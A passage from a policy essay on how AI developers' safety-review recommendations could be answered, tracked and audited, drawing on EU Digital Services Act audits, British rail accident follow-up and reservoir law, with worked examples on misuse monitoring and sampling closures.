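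Regulators in the United States can't yet assign reviewers to AI developers, so a developer that wants a credible review has to limit its own influence by contract. The developer could ask an outside body to choose the reviewer, pay the whole fee into an account outside its control, and commit to giving the reviewer three years of access. It should keep the right to redact sensitive details but give up any veto over publication. If the developer ends the contract early, the reviewer should be free to announce this and explain why.

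## How the operator answers the recommendations

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large online platforms to answer their auditors' recommendations in writing. No American law yet requires this of AI developers. The DSA is a useful model for AI because it already covers algorithms in daily use, such as the recommender systems that determine what people see and the moderation systems that remove illegal posts.

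The strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. The Commission had designated 28 by the end of August 2026, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

### From the audit to the published answer

Article 37 of the DSA sets out a yearly cycle, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds the details:

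1. The platform hires and pays an independent auditor at least once a year. It must give the auditor access to data, staff, premises and test environments, and must not influence the methods or findings. The audit report includes their contract as an annex.
2. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each legal duty: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor that can't reach a conclusion has to explain why.
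3. Where the opinion isn't positive, the auditor recommends specific measures and a time for completing them. It also explains how those measures would affect its conclusion.
4. Within a month of receiving the recommendations, the platform adopts an *audit implementation report*, which is its response plan. If it doesn't carry out a recommendation, it must give reasons and describe any alternative measures it has taken.
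5. The platform sends both reports to the Commission and its national regulator, and publishes them within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove confidential material from the public versions.

Article 37 of the DSA, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, only requires the platform to "take due account" of the recommendations. Nobody has to approve the platform's answer, whereas a dam owner has 60 days to submit a plan, which FERC can change. The Commission can investigate a platform, but to fine it, by up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, the Commission has to show that the platform broke the DSA, and a refusal to follow an auditor's recommendation isn't enough to show that.

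A DSA audit checks compliance, as the Illinois audits of AI developers do, but some of the duties it covers concern safety itself. Article 34 requires platforms to assess the *systemic risks* of their services, such as harm to minors, elections or public security, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. The auditor must examine whether the measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", so in principle it can't pass a platform just for following its own procedures.

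### The first two rounds of audits

Platforms published the first audits in late 2024 and the second round a year later. The figures below come from *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) by KPMG, an accounting firm that audited some of the platforms.

| Result | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 16 | 19 |
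| Positive conclusions on single duties | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions give little information, because a platform that fails one duty gets the same result as one that fails twenty. The conclusions on individual duties are more informative, and the fall from 11% to 6% probably reflects some real repairs. The second audit of Google Play, published by Google (2025), has a category for faults that the company had fixed in line with its implementation report.

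But the three percentages for each year add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If one auditor gives a negative conclusion and the next declines to give any, the share of negatives falls even if the platform has changed nothing. The second round also included four services new to the process.

Platforms did worst on Article 16(5), which requires a platform to promptly tell people who flag content what it decided and how to challenge the decision. In 2025, 43% of the reports were negative on this point, and KPMG found little evidence of lasting fixes.

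### How X answered its auditor

A platform can follow the steps in Article 37 and still leave a recommendation undone, as X (formerly Twitter) did. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the 2024 round to give negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said it had assessed the data risks in a separate document, but it failed to produce that document.

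FTI also criticised X's assessment of a policy called "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", under which X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a way of reducing risk. FTI expected X to also consider whether leaving the posts up created risk.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It said that the Commission was already investigating, that the meaning of the duties was uncertain, and that the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. The last concern was fair, since X might have had to rebuild its whole risk assessment twice. But it could have handed over the missing document and considered both effects of its policy without knowing how the Commission would rule.

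For the next audit, X hired a different firm, BDO. In its September 2025 implementation report, X (2025) explains that BDO gave no opinion on ten provisions under investigation, including those FTI had found X had broken. BDO argued that it lacked the documents behind the Commission's case and so couldn't identify all the relevant risks. Since BDO made no recommendations either, X wrote "not applicable" in many fields of the official response form. FTI's recommendations don't appear in the new report.

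BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body of large accounting firms. Auditors had also withheld conclusions on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round. According to Albert, auditors worry about liability if the Commission later contradicts them. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) points out that Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation, and that an outside opinion would be most useful on those duties.

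The problem was that the previous auditor's recommendations were lost when X changed auditors. X was entitled to make the change, and a fixed term for reviewers has advantages. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, but two years after opening its investigation it still hadn't decided whether X had managed systemic risks properly. A platform that can put off acting until the regulator decides may therefore delay for years.

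### ChatGPT comes under the same duties

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that it was the first AI chatbot to be designated as one. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation.

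The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced that the extra duties apply from January 2027. Under the rules for a first audit, the auditor has until about the start of 2028 to finish its report. OpenAI would have to answer any recommendations within a month of receiving them, and the public should be able to read both documents by about April 2028.

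It is still uncertain how much of ChatGPT the auditor will examine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that many people use the chatbot without searching the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and doesn't appear to have separated its functions. The risk assessment must also cover "related systems", which Vermeulen and Lemoine argue could include the chat function. Even if it doesn't, the model behind the chat function also selects and summarises the search results, so the auditor should have reason to look at how OpenAI trained and tested that model.

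Under the audit rules, an auditor may need to assess chat functions built on large language models. But the DSA covers services that companies offer to the public, so it probably doesn't cover a model that OpenAI uses only internally. Even a thorough DSA audit would therefore be narrower than a periodic safety review of the developer.

### Writing a recommendation that can be closed

Albert found that most recommendations on systemic risk in the first round were vague and procedural. For example, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search each recommended clearer internal policies on when to assess the risks of a new feature before launch. Platforms must do this if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact", but none of these auditors proposed a test for what counts as critical. A platform could quickly write such a policy and truthfully report that it had carried out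 the recommendation, even if it never assessed another feature.

Auditors avoided setting standards partly because they didn't see it as their job. Holznagel reports that EY and Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed in their contract that EY would give no opinions on how to interpret the law. EY often cited Meta's own definitions instead, such as 72 hours for "timely" complaint handling. The auditors had few official benchmarks, and different firms might well have chosen different standards. Holznagel accepts that this would make audits more subjective, but thinks competing interpretations would help everyone work out what the law requires.

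An AI reviewer who writes "improve misuse monitoring" gives the operator the same freedom. The operator could buy a new dashboard and declare the work done. Suppose the reviewer has found that a developer monitors only 10% of the conversations with its coding agent. A recommendation that someone can later close might read:

> Extend automated misuse monitoring from 10% to at least 99% of coding-agent conversations, including those of contractors, so that attackers can't rely on going unobserved. The monitor must flag at least 90% of malware requests. The head of safeguards is responsible for completing this by 31 March 2027. The evidence required is coverage logs for 30 consecutive days and a test in which the auditor plants 200 malware requests and the monitor flags at least 180.

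This version includes a measure, two thresholds, an owner, a date and the evidence required. The owner should be a job rather than a named person, because people leave. The recommendation also states its purpose, so an auditor can object if the operator follows the wording without achieving that purpose, as happened with the crack maps at Oroville.

The evidence clause also needs a rule about repeated tests. A monitor that catches 88% of malware requests is below the threshold, but it has a little over a one in five chance of passing a test by flagging at least 180 of 200 requests. If the operator may take the test three times and keep the best result, that chance rises to just over one in two. The auditor should therefore count every attempt, or allow a new test only after the operator has changed something.

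A precise threshold can also lead the operator to prepare for the test, so the auditor has to keep the 200 requests private. Some findings can't be measured as a percentage. If managers have been ignoring objections from safety staff, the evidence that this has changed could be the records of the next five release decisions, with a written reply to each objection.

### What goes into the response plan

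The EU form for implementation reports is a good starting point for an AI developer's response plan. On the form, a platform lists its planned measures with their milestones, indicators and timing, reports the results of anything it has already done, and explains why the measures will achieve compliance. There are also fields for changes to the platform's own benchmarks, reasons for refusing a recommendation, and alternatives.

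An AI response plan needs a few more entries, shown here for the monitoring example:

| Entry | In the EU form? | What the developer might write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure and milestones | Yes | 50% coverage by 31 January, 99% by 31 March |
| Why it should work | Yes | A trial on 5,000 conversations flagged 93% of planted malware requests |
| Refusal or alternative | Yes | None |
| Responsible job-holder | No | Head of safeguards |
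| Interim protection | No | From 10 January, only verified customers may let the agent install software |
| Versions covered | No | All current versions of the coding agent and their successors |

A month is enough time to write such a plan, even if the repair takes much longer. If the finding is severe, the operator should introduce the interim measure within days and complete the plan afterwards, because a month is too long to go without any protection.

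### Protection while the work is pending

The operator should name an interim measure for every severe finding it can't fix immediately. If it has no such measure, the plan should say so and identify the executive who accepted the risk. This makes it harder for the operator to leave users exposed without anyone having decided to.

The measure has to stay in place until closure because a repair may not work at first, though operators will be tempted to lift the measure when they ship the repair. In the monitoring example, the developer would keep the restriction on installing software until the auditor had seen 30 days of logs and run the test.

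Missing the deadline should also make the restriction stricter. The plan could provide that if coverage hasn't reached 99% by 31 March, the agent loses permission to install software for any customer. The developer would then lose sales by being late, which would give its managers a reason to assign enough engineers. An automatic restriction could hurt customers who did nothing wrong, so the operator should be able to ask someone outside the company for an extension before the deadline.

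### Alternatives and refusals

The operator should be free to propose a cheaper or better solution, but the alternative should meet the same threshold by the same date, and the original recommendation should stay open until the alternative has passed the test. For instance, if the operator prefers to monitor only accounts that request risky permissions, the auditor can plant malware requests across all accounts and count how many the monitoring catches. If an alternative can't meet the threshold, the operator is partly refusing the recommendation and should say so in its plan.

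A good reason for refusing a recommendation is specific enough to check. The operator might show that the reviewer tested an outdated version, that the repair would create a larger risk elsewhere, or that the cost is far out of proportion to the benefit. X's argument that a regulator might later disagree is too general, since any operator could make it about almost any recommendation. An operator waiting for an official decision should at least carry out the parts of a recommendation that would be useful whatever the regulator decides.

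### When a new model replaces the old one

A recommendation should apply to the hazard and the product in which the reviewer found it. If it applied only to one version of a model, a developer that released a new model every four months might never have to meet a six-month deadline.

Suppose a reviewer finds in March that a jailbreak works on 12% of attempts, and recommends reducing this to 2% by September. The developer replaces the model in June, and the jailbreak works on 5% of attempts against the new one. The recommendation stays open with the same reference number and September deadline. If the new model's rate were 1% instead, the recommendation could close once the auditor had repeated the test on every version that customers still use and all of them had passed. This includes older models, which developers often keep available to businesses after replacing them in the public product.

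Sometimes a change to the system makes a recommendation obsolete, for example because the developer has removed the tool that caused the problem. The record should then list the recommendation as "superseded", with the evidence, and the recommendation should reopen if the tool comes back. If the developer has released the model's weights for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies, so a better successor reduces the risk only for people who switch to it. The response plan should state this limit.

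Open recommendations must also stay open when the reviewer changes. The new reviewer should receive the full list and report on each item, as dam reviewers must. It may propose withdrawing a recommendation it disagrees with, but it should have to explain why.

### Who decides when they disagree

Under the EU rules, the contract between the platform and its auditor must include a procedure for disputes during the audit. The procedure helps if the platform withholds data, but it doesn't settle whether a recommendation is right. In practice the platform decides, unless the Commission takes enforcement action.

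AI developers and their reviewers will disagree about facts and about how much risk is acceptable, and the two kinds of disagreement need different people to settle them. If the developer says its monitor catches 93% of malware requests and the reviewer says 70%, a second team can repeat the test within a couple of weeks. If both accept the 70% figure but only the developer considers it good enough, more testing won't settle the disagreement.

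A regulator should decide the second sort of question, since most of the people exposed to the risk are outside the company. The developer's board is too close to the company to decide, and a reviewer who decided would end up managing a system that someone else runs. Where no regulator has the power to decide, the contract can name an outside arbitrator before the review starts and require the developer to publish each decision with its reasons. The developer could still ignore the arbitrator, but it would have to do so publicly.

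The arbitrator should have a deadline of perhaps 30 days. If the reviewer rated a finding as severe, on a scale agreed before the review began, the interim protection should stay in place until the arbitrator decides. Otherwise the developer could gain several months of unrestricted sales just by disputing the finding.

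## How the regulator audits what was done with the recommendations

An operator will want to close recommendations once it has answered its reviewers and done the work, but on Britain's railways the safety regulator makes that decision. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) investigates accidents and writes recommendations, and the railway companies carry them out. The regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), judges what the companies did and reports back to RAIB. In RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), Andrew Hall, its chief inspector at the time, described investigator, regulator and industry as independent parties "with a little bit of inbuilt conflict".

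RAIB's recommendations follow accidents and near misses, so they can't replace a scheduled review of the whole system. Hall warned that a period without serious accidents doesn't necessarily mean the railway is safe. But the follow-up would work much the same way if the recommendations came from a periodic review.

### How British rail handles a recommendation

The legal duty comes from the Railways (Accident Investigation and Reporting) Regulations 2005. RAIB addresses most recommendations to ORR, which passes each one to the company best placed to act. The company must tell ORR what it has done or intends to do. ORR must make sure the company considers the recommendation and acts on it where appropriate.

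Under its published policy, ORR reports to RAIB within twelve months, giving either the measures and their timetable or a full explanation of why there are none. A company that plans no action must explain how it is otherwise controlling the risk. Both the company and ORR must correct anything they reported that turns out to be inaccurate.

A recommendation doesn't bind the company by itself. If persuasion fails, ORR has to use its ordinary powers under health and safety law, which include ordering improvements and stopping dangerous work.

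RAIB made 219 recommendations from 2021 to 2025. Its annual report gives their status as percentages, which correspond to these numbers:

| Status | Meaning | Recommendations | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed | The company considered it and gave evidence of action, or a justification for taking none | 123 | 56.2% |
| Open | Work is continuing | 65 | 29.7% |
| Awaiting response | The regulator has not yet received an answer | 29 | 13.2% |
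| Insufficient response | The answer is inadequate | 2 | 0.9% |
| Superseded | A newer recommendation or later action has replaced it | 0 | 0% |

Many of these recommendations are recent. Of those made from 2020 to 2024, 67.9% were closed by the end of 2025. A few take much longer, and RAIB (2026) still lists open recommendations from accidents in 2011, which are waiting for a government department and another safety regulator.

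The 56.2% includes justified refusals as well as recommendations that companies carried out, because "closed" covers both. ORR's older list, *RAIB recommendation status category descriptions*, had separate categories for recommendations that a company had implemented, implemented by other means, or not implemented. RAIB's *Recommendation Status Report* on a collision at Salisbury shows that "closed" has replaced all three. An AI register should keep these categories separate, because otherwise a developer that refuses half its recommendations could look as diligent as one that carries them all out.

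ORR treats a response as insufficient if the company hasn't shown that it considered the recommendation, proposes action that doesn't address it, or hasn't justified doing nothing. The older definition also covered companies that failed to reply. They now seem to stay under "awaiting response", which sounds much less serious.

### One recommendation from Carmont

On 12 August 2020 a passenger train derailed at Carmont in Aberdeenshire, killing three people. Heavy rain had washed stone onto the track from a badly built drain. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) published its report in March 2022 with 20 recommendations, many of them for Network Rail, which owns and runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure.

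Under recommendation 10, set out in RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* (2022), Network Rail was to work with RSSB, the rail industry's standards body, to assess in detail the measures that limit the harm when bad weather damages earthworks, drains or structures. It was then to draw up a programme, with dates, to fix any weaknesses.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| March 2023 | ORR reports the recommendation as open; Network Rail plans to involve RSSB and outside specialists and obtain an independent report |
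| August 2023 | Network Rail submits a closure statement |
| March 2025 | ORR and Network Rail discuss what is missing; Network Rail proposes another review and will invite RSSB |
| May 2025 | ORR tells RAIB that the recommendation is still open |
| End of 2025 | Still open |

Stewart (2025), the ORR manager who handles RAIB's recommendations, explained in his May letter why ORR had not accepted the closure statement. Network Rail's own staff had done the review, without RSSB or the specialists. They had found mixed results across the regions but judged them satisfactory overall, and they had set no deadlines for the remaining work because they considered it routine. Network Rail also hadn't explained why it thought the existing measures were adequate.

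ORR could see what was missing because it had Network Rail's original plan to compare with the closure statement. This is a good reason to keep an operator's response plan on file and to record every change to it. But ORR and Network Rail didn't discuss the closure statement until March 2025, 19 months later, and until then the list showed the status only as "open". A member of the public couldn't have distinguished recommendation 10 from one that was on schedule. An AI register could solve this with a separate status, "closure refused", and the date of the refusal.

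ORR also declined to close recommendations 2, 7 and 8 when Network Rail first asked. For recommendation 7, which concerned the skills of control room staff, Network Rail had written new competence standards and developed training, but ORR wanted measurable improvements in how the control rooms performed.

ORR was less strict about recommendation 3, on the design of drains. In May 2025 it wanted "credible evidence of embedment", meaning that staff were using the new procedures, before it would report the recommendation as fully addressed. By October, Stewart (2025) had closed it based on a new design manual, better data, new drawings and information about training. He thought Network Rail had gone beyond the recommendation in some respects, but ORR was still writing to the company about how it would check that the changes lasted.

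This recommendation was easier to close because RAIB had asked Network Rail to "review and update" its procedures, and Network Rail had done so. Eleven days after the closure, a passenger train hit a landslip at Shap in Cumbria after heavy rain had overwhelmed the drainage. This doesn't prove that ORR was wrong, since Network Rail couldn't have rebuilt old drains in eleven days and RAIB was still investigating in June 2026. But closing a recommendation about a manual doesn't mean that the drains are safe. A recommendation to "update the testing procedure" for an AI system would probably have the same problem, because the regulator could close it once the procedure was updated, even if the system was no safer.

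### The investigator's flag

RAIB can publicly disagree with the regulator. It first discusses its concern with ORR and, if that doesn't resolve the matter, puts a coloured flag on the recommendation in the next annual report:

- Red means RAIB is concerned that nobody has acted.
- Blue means the action seems inappropriate or insufficient for the risk.
- White means the company has taken substantial action but RAIB still worries about the underlying risk.

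The 2025 report has two white flags. Both are on recommendations made after two passenger trains collided at Salisbury in October 2021, and ORR had closed both recommendations.

In the first case, RAIB had recommended research into how well treatments for slippery rails work and how long they last. RSSB did the research but found little evidence on how long the treatments last. ORR closed the recommendation because the research was thorough and Network Rail had circulated it as best practice. RAIB objected that planners still couldn't tell how often to treat the rails or how much a missed treatment matters.

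The second concerned equipment that automatically brakes a train approaching a signal too fast. RAIB had asked Network Rail to reconsider its decision not to apply a newer design rule to existing installations. Network Rail reconsidered but concluded that upgrading the whole network wasn't reasonably practicable. ORR obtained further evidence on the costs and benefits and closed the recommendation, though RAIB remained concerned about the risk.

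ORR may well have been right about the second, because the same money might save more lives elsewhere. The flag shows readers that the investigators who studied the accident are less satisfied than the regulator, but it doesn't settle who is right or reopen the recommendation.

The flags only help if people can find them. RAIB published a separate status table on the same day as its annual report, and that table has "None" under "RAIB concern" for both Salisbury recommendations. It also omits Carmont recommendations 2 and 19, which were still open in May 2025. In February, RAIB's index had white flags on two other closed recommendations, from accidents at Broughty Ferry and Archway, but the June table has "None" for those as well. These look like clerical errors, but they hide one of the few outside checks on the regulator. Generating every table from a single register would avoid most of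 them.

### Certified safety work at reservoirs

The Reservoirs Act 1975, which covers large raised reservoirs in England and Wales, is closer to a periodic safety review than the rail system is. An independent engineer from an official panel inspects each high-risk reservoir at least every ten years and may recommend measures "in the interests of safety". The owner must carry them out under the supervision of a qualified engineer, who certifies that the work is complete. In England the Environment Agency enforces the Act. If an owner fails to do the work, the agency can do it and recover the cost.

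A certificate makes a named professional responsible for saying that the work is finished. At Oroville, by contrast, the owner's chief dam safety engineer had that duty. AI reviews could use a similar certificate for each serious recommendation that states the model versions tested, the method and the date.

The British certificate also has limits. The owner normally appoints and pays the engineer, so the problems with operators choosing their own reviewers apply. AI has no official panel of qualified engineers. A certificate for a malware filter could be out of date after the next update, while one for a dam repair can remain accurate for years.

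### Who should audit an AI developer's follow-up?

An AI developer's internal audit team, the original reviewer, the next reviewer and the regulator could each do the follow-up audit.

| Candidate | Is it judging its own work? | What does it know? | What can it enforce? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal audit team | Yes, its employer's | The system, the staff and the records | Little; executives can overrule it |
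| Original reviewer | Partly; it has a stake in its own recommendations | What each recommendation was meant to achieve | Nothing beyond its contract, though it may be able to publish |
| Next reviewer | No, unless it inherits its predecessor's judgements | Little at first | Nothing beyond its contract |
| Regulator | Partly, if it approved the response plan | Depends on its staff | Access, deadlines and penalties |

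Carmont recommendation 8 shows the risk of relying on internal checks. A Network Rail working group found irregularities and unsatisfactory incidents in control rooms where internal checks had rated the management satisfactory. The staff who filled in the questionnaires may have answered honestly, but they had no guidance on the questions or scoring and no formal training in the software. An AI developer's audit team could miss problems in the same way if it only checks that each team has completed a form.

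Internal auditors are still useful because they can find unfinished work before an outsider does. Carmont recommendation 9 was for Network Rail to consider how its senior managers monitor whether closed recommendations have taken effect at a working level. Stewart (2025) reported in March that ORR had closed this recommendation. AI developers should also monitor internally whether closed recommendations have taken effect, but their audit teams shouldn't have the final decision.

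The original reviewer is best placed to notice when the operator has followed the wording of a recommendation but missed its purpose. American accident investigators assess the responses to their own recommendations. After a midair collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board made recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). AVweb's *NTSB* reports that in September 2026 the board called 11 of the FAA's 33 responses "unacceptable". That share, a third, is far above the 0.9% of British rail recommendations with an insufficient response, but it comes from a single accident, so the comparison is weak evidence that investigators are stricter than regulators.

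Strictness alone doesn't ensure that recommendations are carried out. For example, one of the disputed recommendations would require more aircraft to carry equipment that warns pilots about nearby traffic, and the FAA hadn't said whether it would make such a rule. The original reviewer may also be too attached to its own solution. If it recommended a better filter and the operator found a cheaper way to stop the same attacks, the reviewer might resist closing the recommendation even after good test results.

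The next reviewer has no such attachment, but if reviewers serve three-year terms, a recommendation wrongly closed in the first year could stay closed for two more years before a new team looks at it. The new team might also simply accept the closure, as Oroville's reviewers accepted their predecessors' work.

The regulator is the best body to decide whether a recommendation can be closed, because it can demand evidence and penalise an operator that doesn't provide it. The main difficulty arises when the regulator approved the plan it is auditing. Suppose it let an operator suspend abusive accounts instead of improving a filter, and the suspensions turn out to be too slow. To keep the recommendation open, the regulator has to admit that it approved a poor plan.

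Two rules would reduce this conflict. The official who approved the plan shouldn't decide whether to close the recommendation, and the test for closing it should measure the original hazard as well as completion of the plan. In this example, the auditor would measure how much malware an attacker can obtain before losing the account. If the developer suspends accounts as agreed but attackers still get the malware they want, the recommendation stays open and the regulator has to revise the plan.

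The regulator can hire a technical team to run such tests. The original reviewer should have the right to flag a closure, as RAIB does. The regulator should have to answer each flag in writing within 30 days, a deadline ORR does not have.

No AI regulator in the United States is responsible for auditing how developers handle the recommendations, but a developer could hire an outside auditor that neither wrote the recommendations nor helped carry them out. The contract should let the auditor publish the status of every recommendation. This would still be weaker than regulation, because the auditor couldn't order the developer to do anything.

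### Choosing which closures to check

Suppose a developer reports that it completed 40 recommendations in a year. The auditor first ranks them by how much harm could follow if the developer is wrong about having completed one. The ranking shouldn't depend on how hard the repair was, since a one-line change to a setting may be all that keeps a dangerous tool switched off.

Checking all 40 thoroughly would take a long time, so the auditor may want to take a sample. Suppose four of the closures are false, meaning that the work is missing or doesn't do what it should. A random check of 10 misses all four only if every false closure is among the 30 that the auditor leaves out. The probability is:

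30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 ≈ 0.30

The auditor therefore has about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four. With 20 checks, the probability of missing all four is 20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38 × 17/37 ≈ 0.05, so the chance of finding at least one rises to about 95%.

| False closures among the 40 | Chance of finding at least one with 10 checks | With 20 checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
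| 2 | 44% | 76% |
| 4 | 70% | 95% |
| 8 | 92% | Over 99% |

Sampling works well for detecting careless record-keeping, which affects many closures, but poorly for finding a single false one. If the only false closure concerns a filter that keeps the model from helping to build weapons, 10 random checks have a 75% chance of missing it. The auditor should therefore check all the most serious items.

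If eight of the 40 closures are grave, the auditor could check those eight and a random 10 of the other 32, 18 in all. If four of the less serious closures are false, the auditor has about an 80% chance of finding at least one. Choosing all 18 at random from the 40 would raise that chance to 92%, but would miss a single false closure, however grave, 55% of the time. Checking every grave closure is worth the small loss in general detection.

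These figures hold only if checking a false closure always exposes it. If a check exposes it only 80% of the time, the chance of finding at least one of the four false closures with 10 checks drops from 70% to about 60%. Checking some closures carefully can therefore be better than checking all of them quickly.

Finding no false closures in a sample also doesn't rule them out among the rest. If nine of the 40 closures were false, 10 random checks would still miss all nine about 5% of the time. The auditor should report how many closures it checked and shouldn't describe the rest as verified. If it finds even one false closure, it should check the others, because it can no longer trust the developer's own reports.

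The auditor must draw the sample itself, after the developer has declared which recommendations are closed. A developer that knew in advance which ten would be checked could prepare those carefully and neglect the rest.

### Evidence, retests and reopening

For each closed recommendation it checks, the auditor needs evidence that the work has had its intended effect. Suppose a recommendation required two people to approve any new permission for a coding agent. The developer's policy document only shows that somebody wrote the rule. The auditor should get the list of permission changes directly from the production system, pick 30 and check that each has two approvals. It should also try to grant a permission with only one approval, because staff could have followed the rule so far without the software enforcing it.

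Filters and other safeguards need a fresh test on the versions now in use, with requests that the developer hasn't seen. They also need a second test about three months later, because the next update may undo the repair. The second test would give the auditor some of the evidence of lasting change that ORR wanted from Network Rail. The auditor could close the recommendation provisionally after the first test and fully after the second.

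The rail system also has a simple rule for reopening closed recommendations. Stewart ended his closure letters by saying that ORR would take no further action unless it learned that the information it had received was inaccurate. This rule is weak because somebody has to notice the error and tell ORR. For AI, a failed retest, a related incident or a failure in a successor model should reopen the recommendation automatically.

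A reopened recommendation should keep its original number and date. Otherwise, a developer could make a two-year-old recommendation look new by closing it and having it reopened. The register should also record who discovered the problem. A developer that reports its own failed repair should get a lighter penalty than one that waits for the auditor to find it, because reporting saves the auditor work and gets the fault fixed sooner.

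### Escalation

In April 2022 a train almost overturned when it took Spital Junction, near Peterborough, far too fast. Another did almost the same there in 2023. Both drivers had misread a signal and accelerated as if the train were going straight on. RAIB investigated both incidents and made recommendations.

After a similar incident at Grantham in February 2025, RAIB wrote to ORR about the danger of relying completely on drivers to react correctly. Another occurred at Grantham in September. A further incident followed at Cambridge Junction in Hertfordshire in December, and ORR called an urgent industry meeting that month. By July 2026 ORR was reporting some progress on joint risk assessments for dangerous junctions, but said there was much more to do. RAIB's June table still lists four recommendations from the two Spital incidents as open.

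Some of this delay is understandable, because several companies share the risk and a technical solution for the whole network would be expensive. But ORR took about ten months to go from the February incident to an urgent meeting. An AI developer can often restrict a feature within hours, so a regulator has less reason to wait. When a developer misses a deadline or fails a retest, the regulator could escalate in steps:

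1. It refuses closure and publishes the reason.
2. It gives the developer 30 days to finish, and requires a named executive to explain the delay to the board.
3. It orders the developer to complete the work by a fixed date.
4. It restricts the affected feature to low-risk customers or switches it off.
5. It fines the developer, or withdraws the model if a narrower restriction wouldn't control the risk.

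For a grave item, the regulator should start at the fourth step unless interim protection is already working. A developer whose model has just failed a test on weapons requests shouldn't get another 30 days to serve that same model to everyone.

Restrictions can also harm people, for example if a hospital depends on the restricted feature or customers move to a less safe competitor. The regulator should therefore use the narrowest restriction that controls the risk, and the developer should be able to appeal quickly. If the failed test concerned a grave risk, the restriction should stay in force during the appeal.

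### The staff and powers a regulator needs

Auditing the follow-up takes far fewer people than reviewing every model. Suppose a regulator oversees ten developers and checks 18 closures a year at each, or 180 in total. If each check takes two people one week, the regulator needs 360 person-weeks a year, or about eight full-time testers working 44 weeks each. If each check took twice as long, it would need about 16. With lawyers, managers and someone to keep the register, a unit of 20 to 25 people might be enough.

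This is a rough estimate, but it is well below the hundreds of auditors that Stein and colleagues thought a public body would need to audit AI. Even this small unit would need several people who can attack a model's safeguards or read its production logs, and developers pay such people very well. It could borrow specialists from a public institute for the hardest tests. RAIB's 2024–25 budget of about £6.1 million gives some idea of what a small expert agency costs, although accident investigation is different work.

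Expertise won't help if the developer can refuse entry. The regulator needs legal powers to:

- obtain documents and logs directly, including those about internal models;
- test systems in use without warning, and interview staff in private;
- refuse or reverse a closure;
- order repairs or interim protection by a fixed date;
- restrict a feature or a model, and fine a developer that disobeys or gives false evidence.

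The regulator also needs a duty to use these powers. The EU's AI Office already has many of them, but it has no deadline for checking that a developer has kept its commitments. A law could require the regulator to decide on every closure request within 60 days, and to publish its reasons if it needs longer. Under such a rule, ORR would have had to publish, before the end of 2023, either a decision on Carmont recommendation 10 or its reasons for the delay.

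### Who audits the regulator

Regulators also close recommendations too easily or tolerate delay, as FERC did when it let Oroville's owner postpone missing calculations. The simplest check is for the regulator to publish each decision with its reasons. ORR does this in its letters to RAIB, so anyone can read why it refused to close recommendation 10 and judge whether its later closure of recommendation 3 was consistent with that refusal. An AI regulator would have to remove details that could help an attacker, but it could publish most of its reasoning.

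A second check is an outside panel that draws its own sample of closures and repeats the tests. It could pick 20 closures a year from across all developers, giving priority to those that involve serious problems or that the original reviewer flagged. If the panel found several false closures, the regulator's methods would need review as well as the developers'. The panel should report to the legislature, because a regulator that appointed the panel itself might choose lenient members.

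Peer review is cheaper. In 2025, investigation bodies from other European countries reviewed RAIB for the first time and suggested no changes. That is reassuring, but peers face similar pressures and may share RAIB's habits. They also reviewed RAIB, not ORR, so their approval isn't evidence of how well ORR judges whether a recommendation can be closed.

Regulators sometimes have to carry out recommendations themselves. RAIB's June table, for example, includes an open recommendation to ORR from an accident at Eden Park station in February 2020. In such cases the regulator can't judge its own response. Under the rail rules, a public body that receives a recommendation has to answer RAIB directly. An AI regulator should likewise answer the reviewer, and the outside panel should decide when the recommendation can be closed.

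If legislators reward the regulator for a high closure rate, it can raise that rate by accepting weaker evidence that recommendations were carried out. The share of sampled closures that fail a later retest is a better measure, especially alongside the age of the oldest grave recommendations still open. The outside panel should calculate both, because the regulator could lower the failure rate by choosing easier retests.
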